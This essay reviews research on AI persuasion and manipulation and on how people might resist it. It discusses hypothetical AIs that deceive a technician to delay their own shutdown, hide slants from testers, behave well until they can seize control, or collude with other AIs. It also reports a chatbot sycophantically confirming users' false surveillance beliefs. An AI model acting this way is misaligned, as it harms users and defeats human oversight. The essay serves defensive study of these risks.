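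The noise in people's reactions makes learning slow. Suppose an AI wants to know which of two approaches shifts opinions more, that the true difference is 1 point, and that individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, it needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 1² ≈ 6,300 conversations for each approach

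At 14 minutes each, these conversations would take almost 1,500 hours per approach. This is expensive for a university, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could collect that much conversation in minutes, if it could measure the results. So feedback may not be scarce for small, common effects, such as getting users to accept a suggestion. It would remain very scarce for the rare, drastic acts that a hypnotic AI would have to cause, because an AI can't practise inducing thousands of betrayals without attracting attention. It might practise on simulated people instead, but it would then learn any mistakes in the simulation.

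Societies are harder still to predict, because small events can have large consequences. Weather forecasts have a similar problem, since small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every month, making the initial data a thousand times more accurate keeps the forecast useful for only about ten more months, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. So a superintelligence might understand a country vastly better than any politician and still be unable to plan that country's politics ten years ahead. It might not need to, because it could adjust its plans as events unfolded. The limit would matter most for plans that required a long chain of events to go right the first time.

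### Is intelligence a single power?

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) objects that AI doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that people can extrapolate from animals to humans and on to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

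Alexander replied that he needs only the obvious fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He says later models will be better still, and he sees no reason why progress should stop just below the human level. He also cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He concedes that AIs will be worse than humans at some things for a while, but says that if they keep improving they should eventually overtake us even at those. He compares Pinker's argument to a spoof paper which "proved" that machines can't be bigger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

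Alexander has a better forecasting record than Pinker. In their 2022 exchanges about GPT-3, Pinker was among those more impressed by the model's blunders than by its abilities, according to Aaronson in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reports that Pinker now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become.

But even if an AI becomes better than every human at persuasion, it may not become much better. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, asks "Smarter at what?", and the answer matters because some tasks leave more room for skill than others. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful ten-year-old, but chess programs kept improving long after they had beaten the world champion. Honest persuasion sometimes has a limit, as in the earlier example, where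 no prosecutor could win more than 60% of his cases, but nobody has proved a similar limit for manipulation.

Pinker's point about observation also holds despite Alexander's reply. However intelligent an AI is, it can't deduce from first principles that the technician's father lost his job over a failed backup. It has to learn this from her or somebody else who knows.

Pinker returned to the dispute in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with the forecast "AI 2027", co-written by Alexander. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligence behaves well until people think they have solved how to control it, and then kills them with biological weapons. Pinker rejects this scenario, but it requires no hypnotic powers, because the AI only has to convince people that it is safe, which they have every reason to hope is true.

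### Signals and sales resistance

Animals were influencing one another long before humans could talk. In *Animal signals: information or manipulation?* (1978), the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that we should think of animal signals more as a way for one animal to use another's muscles than as a way of sharing information. A male cricket sings and a female walks to his burrow, so he doesn't have to drag her there. Natural selection favours signals that benefit the sender, whether or not they benefit the receiver.

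Krebs and Dawkins added in *Animal signals: mind-reading and manipulation* (1984) that selection also favours receivers that can predict what others will do and resist signals that harm them. When the interests of senders and receivers conflict, senders evolve louder and more repetitive signals while receivers evolve more "sales resistance". A quiet signal is enough when their interests coincide.

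If people have been through a similar arms race with one another, they should have defences against human persuaders. It may also mean that an AI has less room for improvement in persuasion than in mathematics, which evolution had little reason to make us good at. But this kind of resistance is never complete, because ignoring every signal is also costly. Suppose that heeding a signal brings a benefit *B* when it is honest and a cost *C* when it is deceptive, and that a fraction *d* of signals are deceptive. Listening pays on average as long as

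(1 − *d*) × *B* > *d* × *C*, or *d* < *B* / (*B* + *C*)

An anglerfish lures small fish with something that looks like food. A fish that avoided everything resembling the lure would never be fooled by it, but it would miss many real meals, and anglerfish are rare.

A useful AI could be in the anglerfish's position. If a deception harms a politician 50 times as much as a piece of good advice helps, the politician still benefits on average from listening as long as fewer than 1 in 51 pieces of advice are deceptive. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* answers the objection about people's interests by arguing that the AI would not have to talk people into believing things against their interests, because trusting such a competent adviser would usually be good for them. The essay imagines a politician who ignores the AI's warning about an infrastructure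 bill, sees the bill cost the state $40 million, and learns to listen next time.

Mercier describes checking an adviser's record as one defence, but this gives no protection against an AI that behaves perfectly until it has something important to gain, because its record up to that point would be the same as an honest AI's. Human fraudsters also build up good records, as Madoff did by paying out withdrawals for years, but this takes them money and effort. An AI could do it by giving good advice to millions of people as part of its job.

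Other defences also depend on the opponent being human. We tend to trust somebody who spends hours listening to our troubles, partly because a person who didn't care would rather do something else. An AI gives up almost nothing by listening for hours, so its doing so is much weaker evidence of its intentions. People also watch faces and listen for hesitation to detect deception, but a chatbot has no face and no reason to hesitate.

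Evolution is far too slow to correct this, but people can learn defences within a lifetime. Most email users now ignore scams that promise them a share of a prince's fortune. Film audiences don't run from a realistic approaching train, because they know they are in a cinema. Knowing that an adviser is an AI might protect people in a similar way, although many people already trust advisers they know are AIs. People would also have to survive the first few deceptions to learn from them, and they might not if an AI waited until it could seize control.

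### When a small advantage is enough

The strongest argument that a superintelligence could far surpass the best human persuaders is that human brains are physical systems that nobody designed to be secure, so there are probably inputs that would make them do surprising things. But that doesn't mean an AI could find those inputs by talking to people. Even if some sequence of sounds would make a technician attack her colleague, an AI might need a scan of her brain and a million failed attempts to discover it.

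People refuse things that are plainly bad for them, which is the strongest argument on the other side, but this protects them only from requests that look bad. An AI trying to get a contract, a password or a delay could ask when agreeing seemed sensible, or approach somebody else if the first person refused.

A modest advantage can also add up over many decisions. Suppose an AI and its human rivals give officials opposing advice on 101 decisions, and the AI gets its way 60% of the time. If the decisions were independent, the AI would have about a 98% chance of winning a majority of them. The officials would all remember turning the AI down, and wouldn't have experienced anything like hypnosis.

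## Would people notice?

Officials who remember turning an AI down have little reason to suspect it is steering them. They might still find out by catching it in a lie, discovering that an AI was behind an account they trusted, or noticing that their own opinions had moved. In experiments, most people do badly at all three. A society can look for manipulation in ways an individual can't, for example by comparing thousands of conversations or testing the AI itself.

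### Catching a lie

In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. Participants were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Police officers and judges do no better than students.

People are so poor at detecting lies that their suspicions are almost useless against a speaker who rarely lies. If 50 of an AI's 1,000 statements were false, an average listener would suspect about 24 of them and about 370 of the 950 true ones, so only 6% of the suspicions would be right.

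An AI may also have advantages over human liars. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent. A fluent chatbot seldom seems incompetent. Bond and DePaulo found that people look deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, but that may matter less in typed text.

But the people in these studies had to judge on the spot. The technician can phone her manager and learn that nobody cancelled the shutdown, however sincere the AI's message sounded. The 54% figure therefore understates the risk an AI takes when it lies about things people can check.

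### Telling an AI from a person

The technician knows she is dealing with an AI, but an AI swarm works only if people don't know they are dealing with AIs. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had students and paid volunteers exchange messages with a person and an AI at the same time. After five minutes, the participants had to say which was the person. The table gives the results of 1,023 such games.

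| AI system | How often people took it for the human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a character to play | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character to play | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character to play | 21% |

If people had been guessing, each system would have scored about 50%. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so people were noticing some difference between it and the real person but drawing the wrong conclusion.

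Most people trying to spot a chatbot made small talk and learned little from it. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. People did better when they said something bizarre or told the other party to ignore all previous instructions. Those who often used chatbots were not consistently better at spotting one.

The participants knew that one of the two was a machine, whereas someone reading a forum gets no such warning. Five minutes is short, and an AI might give itself away over several weeks. But the models in this experiment are much weaker than today's best.

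### Opinions that move unnoticed

People who know that a machine is involved may still not notice how it affects their opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About two thirds of them had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set it to favour one side.

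In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation, or about 6 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30.

Few people saw the bias. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, only 10% said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those it contradicted, 30% did, but only about 20% thought it had influenced their argument. (The researchers asked about people's earlier opinions only at the end, so they may have put some people in the wrong group.)

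Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the AI, so laziness doesn't explain much of this. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people partly infer what they think from what they find themselves writing.

Two later experiments, with 2,582 people, covered weightier subjects, including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were again unaware of the bias and of its influence on them. Warning people that the assistant might be biased, either before or after they used it, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. The new information in the suggestions didn't fully explain the shift, which makes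 this look more like manipulation than persuasion. *Science Advances* published the results in March 2026.

Researchers have found something similar with non-political judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Working with a biased AI also made their own judgements more biased.

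*Reactive Writers* (2026) observes that researchers still lack a detailed understanding of how a writing assistant's biased suggestions influence people by introducing new ideas. These experiments also do not establish how long the new opinions last. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' study, the effects of much longer conversations had mostly faded after some months.

### The Zurich experiment

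Everyone in those experiments had agreed to take part in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, without members' consent. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to a reply that makes them reconsider.

The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. The account then waited, usually about 15 minutes, to avoid replying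 suspiciously fast.

| Who wrote the reply | Share of replies that earned a delta |
| --- | --- |
| AI that also had the poster's age, sex, politics and so on, guessed from earlier posts | 18% |
| AI that had only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas before | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

These figures probably exaggerate the AI's advantage. The human figure includes hasty replies from casual visitors, though the best AI version also did better than 98% of the forum's most successful debaters. The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those the posters later deleted, leaving 478. The percentages imply that the AI earned about 70 deltas on those 478 posts. Even if it had earned none on the deleted posts, its rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

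Deltas are harder to interpret. One reader of Retraction Watch doubted that the changes of mind they record carry over into people's ordinary lives, and nobody followed up to check. The figures also don't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the invented life stories, which readers couldn't verify.

The community found out because the researchers emailed the forum's moderators, who told everyone else in late April 2025, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The researchers wrote in their draft that users never raised the concern that an AI had written the comments.

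Reddit's software may have been better than its users at spotting the accounts. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports a spokesperson's claim that the company had identified most of them before the researchers came forward. Reddit had an interest in saying so, but there is some support in a news report reposted by Administrata, which says that automatic spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts. Spam filters can react to how an account behaves, so they may have caught these accounts without recognising that an AI was writing for them.

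The persuasion figures come from a short draft that no journal or other independent reviewer has checked. The moderators asked the university to block publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but at first said that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate because the risks to users were minimal. Reddit then threatened legal action (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*), and the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish.

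### Influence that people welcome

People may also fail to object because they like what the AI is doing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot from one week of December 2025. They looked for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

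Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

In these conversations, the chatbot agreed too strongly with something the user already believed more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. For example, some users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them, and the chatbot answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". They then came back with a more elaborate version and asked it to confirm that too.

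Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and most of these users went on believing them. Ratings were below average only where people seemed to have acted or judged against their own values. Some had sent a former partner a message written by the chatbot and regretted it immediately.

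The difference makes sense, because somebody who sends a bad message soon sees the reply, while somebody who wrongly believes that the neighbours are watching may never come across anything that disproves it. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulation would therefore tend to miss the most successful cases.

This study doesn't show that Claude was trying to manipulate anyone. It also can't establish that users preferred the distortion itself, because nobody knows how they would have rated a more sceptical answer. Users who rate conversations may not be typical. The classifier was also a Claude model, and although its ratings were within one level of human judges' more than 95% of the time, the scale had only four levels.

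### What outsiders can see

If individuals don't notice, researchers or journalists might, but they would first need to know what the AI was telling people in private conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that outside researchers have had to choose between AI companies' own analyses, which often address the companies' own questions, and public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use. Anthropic has let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude's usage data, in a trial it hopes to expand.

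Even with full access, a fact-checker might find nothing wrong, because an AI can steer people with true statements alone, as the example of the prosecutor showed. To detect this, the checker would have to decide which facts a fair adviser would have mentioned, and reasonable people disagree about that.

The effects are also hard to see, because nobody knows what people would have believed without the AI. If support for a policy rises by a percentage point in a year, the cause might be the AI, the news or the price of petrol. Researchers usually address this by comparing people who used the AI with people who didn't.

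Suppose the AI shifts opinions by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and that opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points. Researchers want a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. They need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 1² ≈ 14,100 people in each group

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The number grows with the square of the precision required. A shift of 6 points, about what Jakesch and colleagues' assistant would have produced on this scale, takes only about 390 people per group, and they had roughly 500.

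Even a shift of 1 point can decide a close vote. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on 50, it moves about 1.3% of people across the middle of the scale. That would turn a tied referendum into a win by 51.3% to 48.7%.

A government or a large company could easily survey 28,000 people. It would need fewer if it surveyed everyone both before and after. If the first and second answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 5,100 people per group would be enough.

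The bigger difficulty is finding people whom the AI has not influenced. People who never use chatbots tend to differ from those who do, perhaps by being older, and that could easily shift their answers by more than 1 point. A larger survey would measure the gap between the two groups more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much of the gap the AI caused. Non-users also talk to users and read articles that users wrote with the AI's help, so part of the effect reaches them.

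| Share of the effect that reaches the comparison group | Difference left to detect | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 point | 14,100 |
| Half | 0.5 points | 56,400 |
| Nine tenths | 0.1 points | 1.4 million |
| All of it | 0 | No number is enough |

The company that runs the AI is in a better position to notice, because it could give a random selection of users a different version and compare the two groups. But it would need a version without the same slant, and a reason to make the comparison. It would also have to start early, since a comparison that begins after everybody's opinions have changed can't recover what they were before.

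### Testing the AI instead

It is much easier to look for a slant in the AI's answers than in the opinions of its users. Suppose a fair chatbot would put each side's best argument first half the time, and a slanted one favours one side 55% of the time. To have the same 80% chance of detecting this, a tester needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 780 answers

A program could collect these in minutes, without human volunteers. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, most participants thought the assistant's suggestions were balanced, but separate raters who labelled the full sentences it had suggested judged that 86% supported the side it was set to favour.

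Researchers can also measure a model's influence by having people talk to it under controlled conditions. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx did this in DeliberationBench, a test in which 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading models. They found evidence of substantial influence. To help judge whether it was harmful, they compared it with opinion changes in four deliberative polls, which survey people before and after organised discussions of an issue.

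Large schemes also tend to leak. Recruits may report the AI, and any account in a swarm may attract attention. If each of 1,000 accounts had a 1% chance of being exposed, at least one almost certainly would be, and investigators might use it to find others that followed the same plan. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were noticed.

This is good evidence that today's systems are clumsy, but weaker evidence of what a superintelligence could hide. We know only about the schemes that came out, so we can't tell what fraction of all schemes they represent. Some take a very long time to come out, as Madoff's did. A chatbot that slants its ordinary answers also has no accomplices who could expose it and no fake accounts that could be shut down.

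### A more careful AI

An AI that wanted to avoid discovery could say only true things, influence only people who were unlikely to complain, and make its slant smaller. Each precaution would somewhat reduce its influence. Reducing the slant from 55% to 51% would make it a fifth as large, yet testers who knew what to look for could still find it with about 19,600 answers, which is not many for a program to collect.

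A manipulative AI would do better to behave well whenever it suspected a test. Models already recognise some tests, and Williams and Carroll trained models that learned to manipulate only the few vulnerable users. A tester who poses as an average user would see nothing wrong with such a model. Testers could use real conversations or pose as many different kinds of people, but they might not think of the kind the AI was targeting.

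Researchers can test part of this by training hidden slants into some copies of a model and asking a second team to find which copies have them. They could repeat the test with subtler slants and more capable models to see whether hiding improves faster than searching. They could also have an AI design the slants. But the results would apply only to the AIs that took part, and a superintelligence might use methods that neither team had imagined.

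Finding nothing is more reassuring when the search was more likely to catch manipulation. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a popular AI is secretly steering its users. If a search that would catch such an AI 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. For a more careful AI that the same search would catch only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9.5%, so the result should barely change anyone's mind, whether they began worried or dismissive.

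## What could people do to resist?

Even if people can't tell whether an AI is manipulating them, they can make themselves harder to manipulate. Researchers have tested warnings and training on individuals. Organisations can also use rules that don't depend on anybody detecting the manipulation.

### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether that knowledge makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue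 for the policy and hide that it was trying to persuade.

Attitudes moved by 12.6 points out of 100 in the first group, 13.1 in the second and 6.3 in the third. So the label made no measurable difference, and the instructions halved the shift in attitudes.

The label may have failed partly because it told people nothing new, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. But labels can fail even when they are informative. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans written messages about public policies. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the label told many readers something new, yet it didn't significantly change how much the messages persuaded them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research,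 describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still move towards its conclusion.

Telling people about a possible motive seems to work better. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some participants a short warning that AIs can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. Warnings reduced the change in attitudes by about 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale when the results were pooled in points. Also telling people which side the AI would take gave no detectable extra protection. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly, so they weren't simply learning to dismiss everything an AI tells them. The paper has not yet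 been peer reviewed.

Other researchers have tried warning people during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. From the third reply onward, about half saw the chatbot's manipulative wording highlighted, with the tactics named and an explanation of what aim they might serve. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, gave people an animated dog, run by a separate AI, that monitored their conversation with a chatbot and alerted them to manipulation. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book with help from a chatbot that was secretly promoting a fifth of the books. One group got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels on those books.

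| Defence | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing the chatbot's instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Change in attitude | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% |
| Live explanations of tactics and aims (Smith and colleagues) | Change in belief | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | 78% |
| Live alerts from a separate AI (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | How often people followed the recommendations the chatbot steered them to | 71.7% | 53.7% | 25% |
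| Warning and "Sponsored" labels (Salvi and colleagues) | How often people chose a promoted book | 61.2% | 55.5% | 9%, not statistically significant |

The shoppers may have done worst because they had no opinion to defend. Learning that a shop wants to sell you a particular book also doesn't tell you which other book you would prefer. Salvi and colleagues reduced the chatbot's success rate far more, from 61.2% to 40.7%, by telling it to hide what it was doing. So monitoring might protect people even if it never catches a manipulator, as long as the manipulator has to be subtle to avoid being caught.

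Warnings can also help people who are bad at spotting manipulation. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, yet the live alerts made people less likely to do what the chatbot was steering them toward. The study had only 150 people in five groups, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The most effective warnings told people what the AI was trying to achieve. Researchers could check these warnings because they had chosen the chatbot's aim. Nobody writes a misaligned AI's real aims into its instructions, so publishing the instructions would not reveal them. A general warning doesn't require knowing the AI's aims, so it is more useful against such an AI, but people may stop noticing it if it appears above every conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of their disclosure may also weaken as people get used to it.

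### Training people in advance

Another approach is to show people weakened examples of manipulative techniques before they encounter real ones. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. Researchers have mostly tried it against misinformation, using games and short videos. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos, and proposes similar training for people who use AI.

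Researchers disagree about whether inoculation improves people's judgement or just makes them more suspicious. Suppose somebody sees 50 false headlines and 50 true ones. Before training, she rejects 30 of the false ones and 10 of the true ones. The table shows two effects training might have on her (the numbers are invented).

| | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
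| Before training | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| After training that improves her judgement | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| After training that only makes her suspicious | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

A study that counted only false headlines would report the same success whether training had made people better at telling true from false or just more suspicious of everything. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a 2023 reanalysis of earlier experiments that looked at true headlines as well as false ones and found only added suspicion. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a study of one of the best-known training games, found much the same.

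Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) combined data from 37,025 people in 33 experiments and found that training improved judgement without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford finds this fairly convincing, but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognise, combining them would not correct it.

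It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. In another meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 35 of the 42 studies measured the effect immediately.

There is less evidence that such training works against a chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed some participants on manipulative techniques beforehand, and this didn't significantly change how often they followed the chatbot's recommendations, though with about 30 people per group the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. I also expect training to help less against a more careful AI. People can learn to recognise flattery and false urgency, but they may have nothing to recognise if an AI steers them by choosing which true facts to mention. Practice at arguing isn't an obvious substitute. Clark reports that coaching narrowed the gap between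 elite debaters and AI without closing it, but that coaching taught the debaters to persuade, not to resist persuasion.

### Refusing to be argued into things

Someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones could decide not to let arguments persuade them at all. Alexander, Pinker's opponent in the dispute about superintelligence, defended this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's books of pseudohistory and found them obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. He finally stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were almost as convincing and whose theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and has since accepted what archaeology professors say.

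His reasoning follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(convincing argument | claim is true) / P(convincing argument | claim is false)

Suppose the technician thinks there is a 5% chance that switching off the server would destroy data, or odds of 1 to 19. A colleague then argues convincingly that it would. If he can make a convincing case for 80% of true claims but only 20% of false ones, his argument multiplies the odds by 4, and her estimate should rise to about 17%. But an AI that can argue convincingly for any claim, true or false, multiplies the odds by 1, so her estimate should stay at 5% however good its argument sounds.

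Oddly, this defence gets stronger as the AI becomes more persuasive, provided people know how persuasive it is. If the technician knew that the AI could make a convincing case for anything, its arguments would not persuade her. It would have to offer evidence that she could check herself, like a backup log.

Alexander thinks that most people already behave this way, by refusing to believe anything that sounds weird, and that they are right to. But he also thinks that people who take strange arguments seriously, though more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, are the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

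The policy has two weaknesses against an AI. It filters out weird beliefs but not ordinary requests, such as a request to leave a server on for another hour. It also requires independent experts to defer to. Alexander could defer to archaeologists because they had formed their views without Velikovsky's help. If they had all got their views from the same AI, deferring to them would amount to deferring to the AI.

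### When the AI is the best adviser

People can lose a great deal by ignoring the best available adviser, whereas they lose almost nothing by ignoring a crank. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that officials who distrust their AIs will work more slowly and lose out to those who don't.

Suppose a minister has 100 decisions to make and gets 60% of them right on her own. Her AI deliberately misleads her on two of them and gets 90% of the other 98 right. If she always follows it, she gets about 88 of those 98 right, compared with about 59 on her own. She also gets the other two wrong, whereas on her own she would get 1.2 of them right on average. Ignoring the AI is therefore worthwhile only if each of those two mistakes does at least as much harm as about 25 ordinary ones.

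She can treat some decisions differently from others. Suppose she makes the ten most dangerous ones without the AI, and these include the two where it would mislead her. She would then get only about two more of the ordinary decisions wrong, and she would have a 60% chance of getting each of the dangerous ones right.

This works only if she can tell which decisions are dangerous. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* warns in its author's comments that many decisions could be harmless individually but catastrophic together. The example given is losing trust in a particular human adviser, which the minister might never think to put on her list.

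### Asking a second AI

The minister could ask another AI to check the first one. This would help most if the two were unlikely to go wrong together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both are misaligned, so she will nearly always have at least one honest adviser. If the second is a copy of the first, the chance that both are misaligned is still 10%, so the check would add to her confidence without reducing her risk.

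Two AIs from different companies fall between these cases. They may have learned from much of the same text, including any that somebody planted to corrupt them. If both companies trained on human ratings, both models may have learned to tell people what they want to hear. The minister would then get two flattering opinions of her plan and might take their agreement as confirmation.

Even models with different flaws could have a common interest. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* says AIs with different goals might still collude. For example, an AI might keep quiet about another's lies if exposing them would lead people to restrict all AIs. The essay adds that an honest AI must also be able to notice the deception. If another AI summarises a minister's documents and the honest one sees only the summaries, it can't tell what the other left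 out.

An open disagreement between the two AIs might not settle anything either. The essay suggests that the minister might trust one of them disproportionately, or dismiss the disagreement as the sort of mistake AIs make. Researchers hope that structured debates between AIs can help people find the truth, but the essay doesn't present debate as foolproof.

A second AI is more promising when it has a narrow job whose results people can check. A much simpler program could read the server's log and report whether the backup had finished. It wouldn't have to out-argue the first AI, and a technician could check the same line of the log. But somebody has to know what to ask it. Monitors also make mistakes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which faulty ones steered people away from accurate information.

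### Rules that don't rely on judgement

Banks require a second signature for large payments because they don't expect each cashier to see through every fraudster. Similar procedures could protect people from an AI, because they still work when the AI has completely convinced one person.

Requiring several approvals is the most familiar of these. It works much less well if one source can mislead all the approvers at once. Let *p* be the AI's chance of persuading each of *n* approvers separately, and *c* the chance that something they all rely on, such as a summary written by the AI, misleads everyone. The AI then gets its way with probability

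*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 20% and *c* = 5%, the AI has about a 5.8% chance of succeeding against three approvers. Adding a fourth reduces this only to about 5.2%. Giving one of the three a source of information that the AI can't influence would reduce it much more, because this removes most of *c*.

A delay gives people time to check a claim and talk to somebody who hasn't heard it, but it also gives the AI more time to persuade them if it can keep talking to them. A delay can also be the AI's goal, as in the server example, where it is trying to get the technician to put off the shutdown. A rule that she must wait a day before doing anything drastic would let it succeed. Instead, the shutdown should go ahead at six o'clock unless two people agree to postpone it. More generally, the outcome when nobody can agree should be the one that is safest if the AI is lying.

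People can protect themselves from forgeries by confirming messages in person. If the AI tells the technician that her manager has cancelled the shutdown, she can walk down the corridor and ask. An AI can imitate a manager's writing, and perhaps her voice, far more easily than it can impersonate her face to face. But asking only establishes what the manager really thinks, so it doesn't help if the AI has already persuaded the manager.

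All these procedures get in the way of some legitimate work. If each of three approvers wrongly refuses 10% of good requests, together they will block 27% of them. People who find this frustrating may want to abolish the approval rule, and an AI could encourage them with accurate figures about lost time. Changing a safeguard should therefore require at least as many approvals as getting past it.

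### Could developers deal with it?

An AI's developers could also try to make it less manipulative. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* expects this to limit the damage. The commenter also suspects that companies will restrict what their models say about the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned or conscious.

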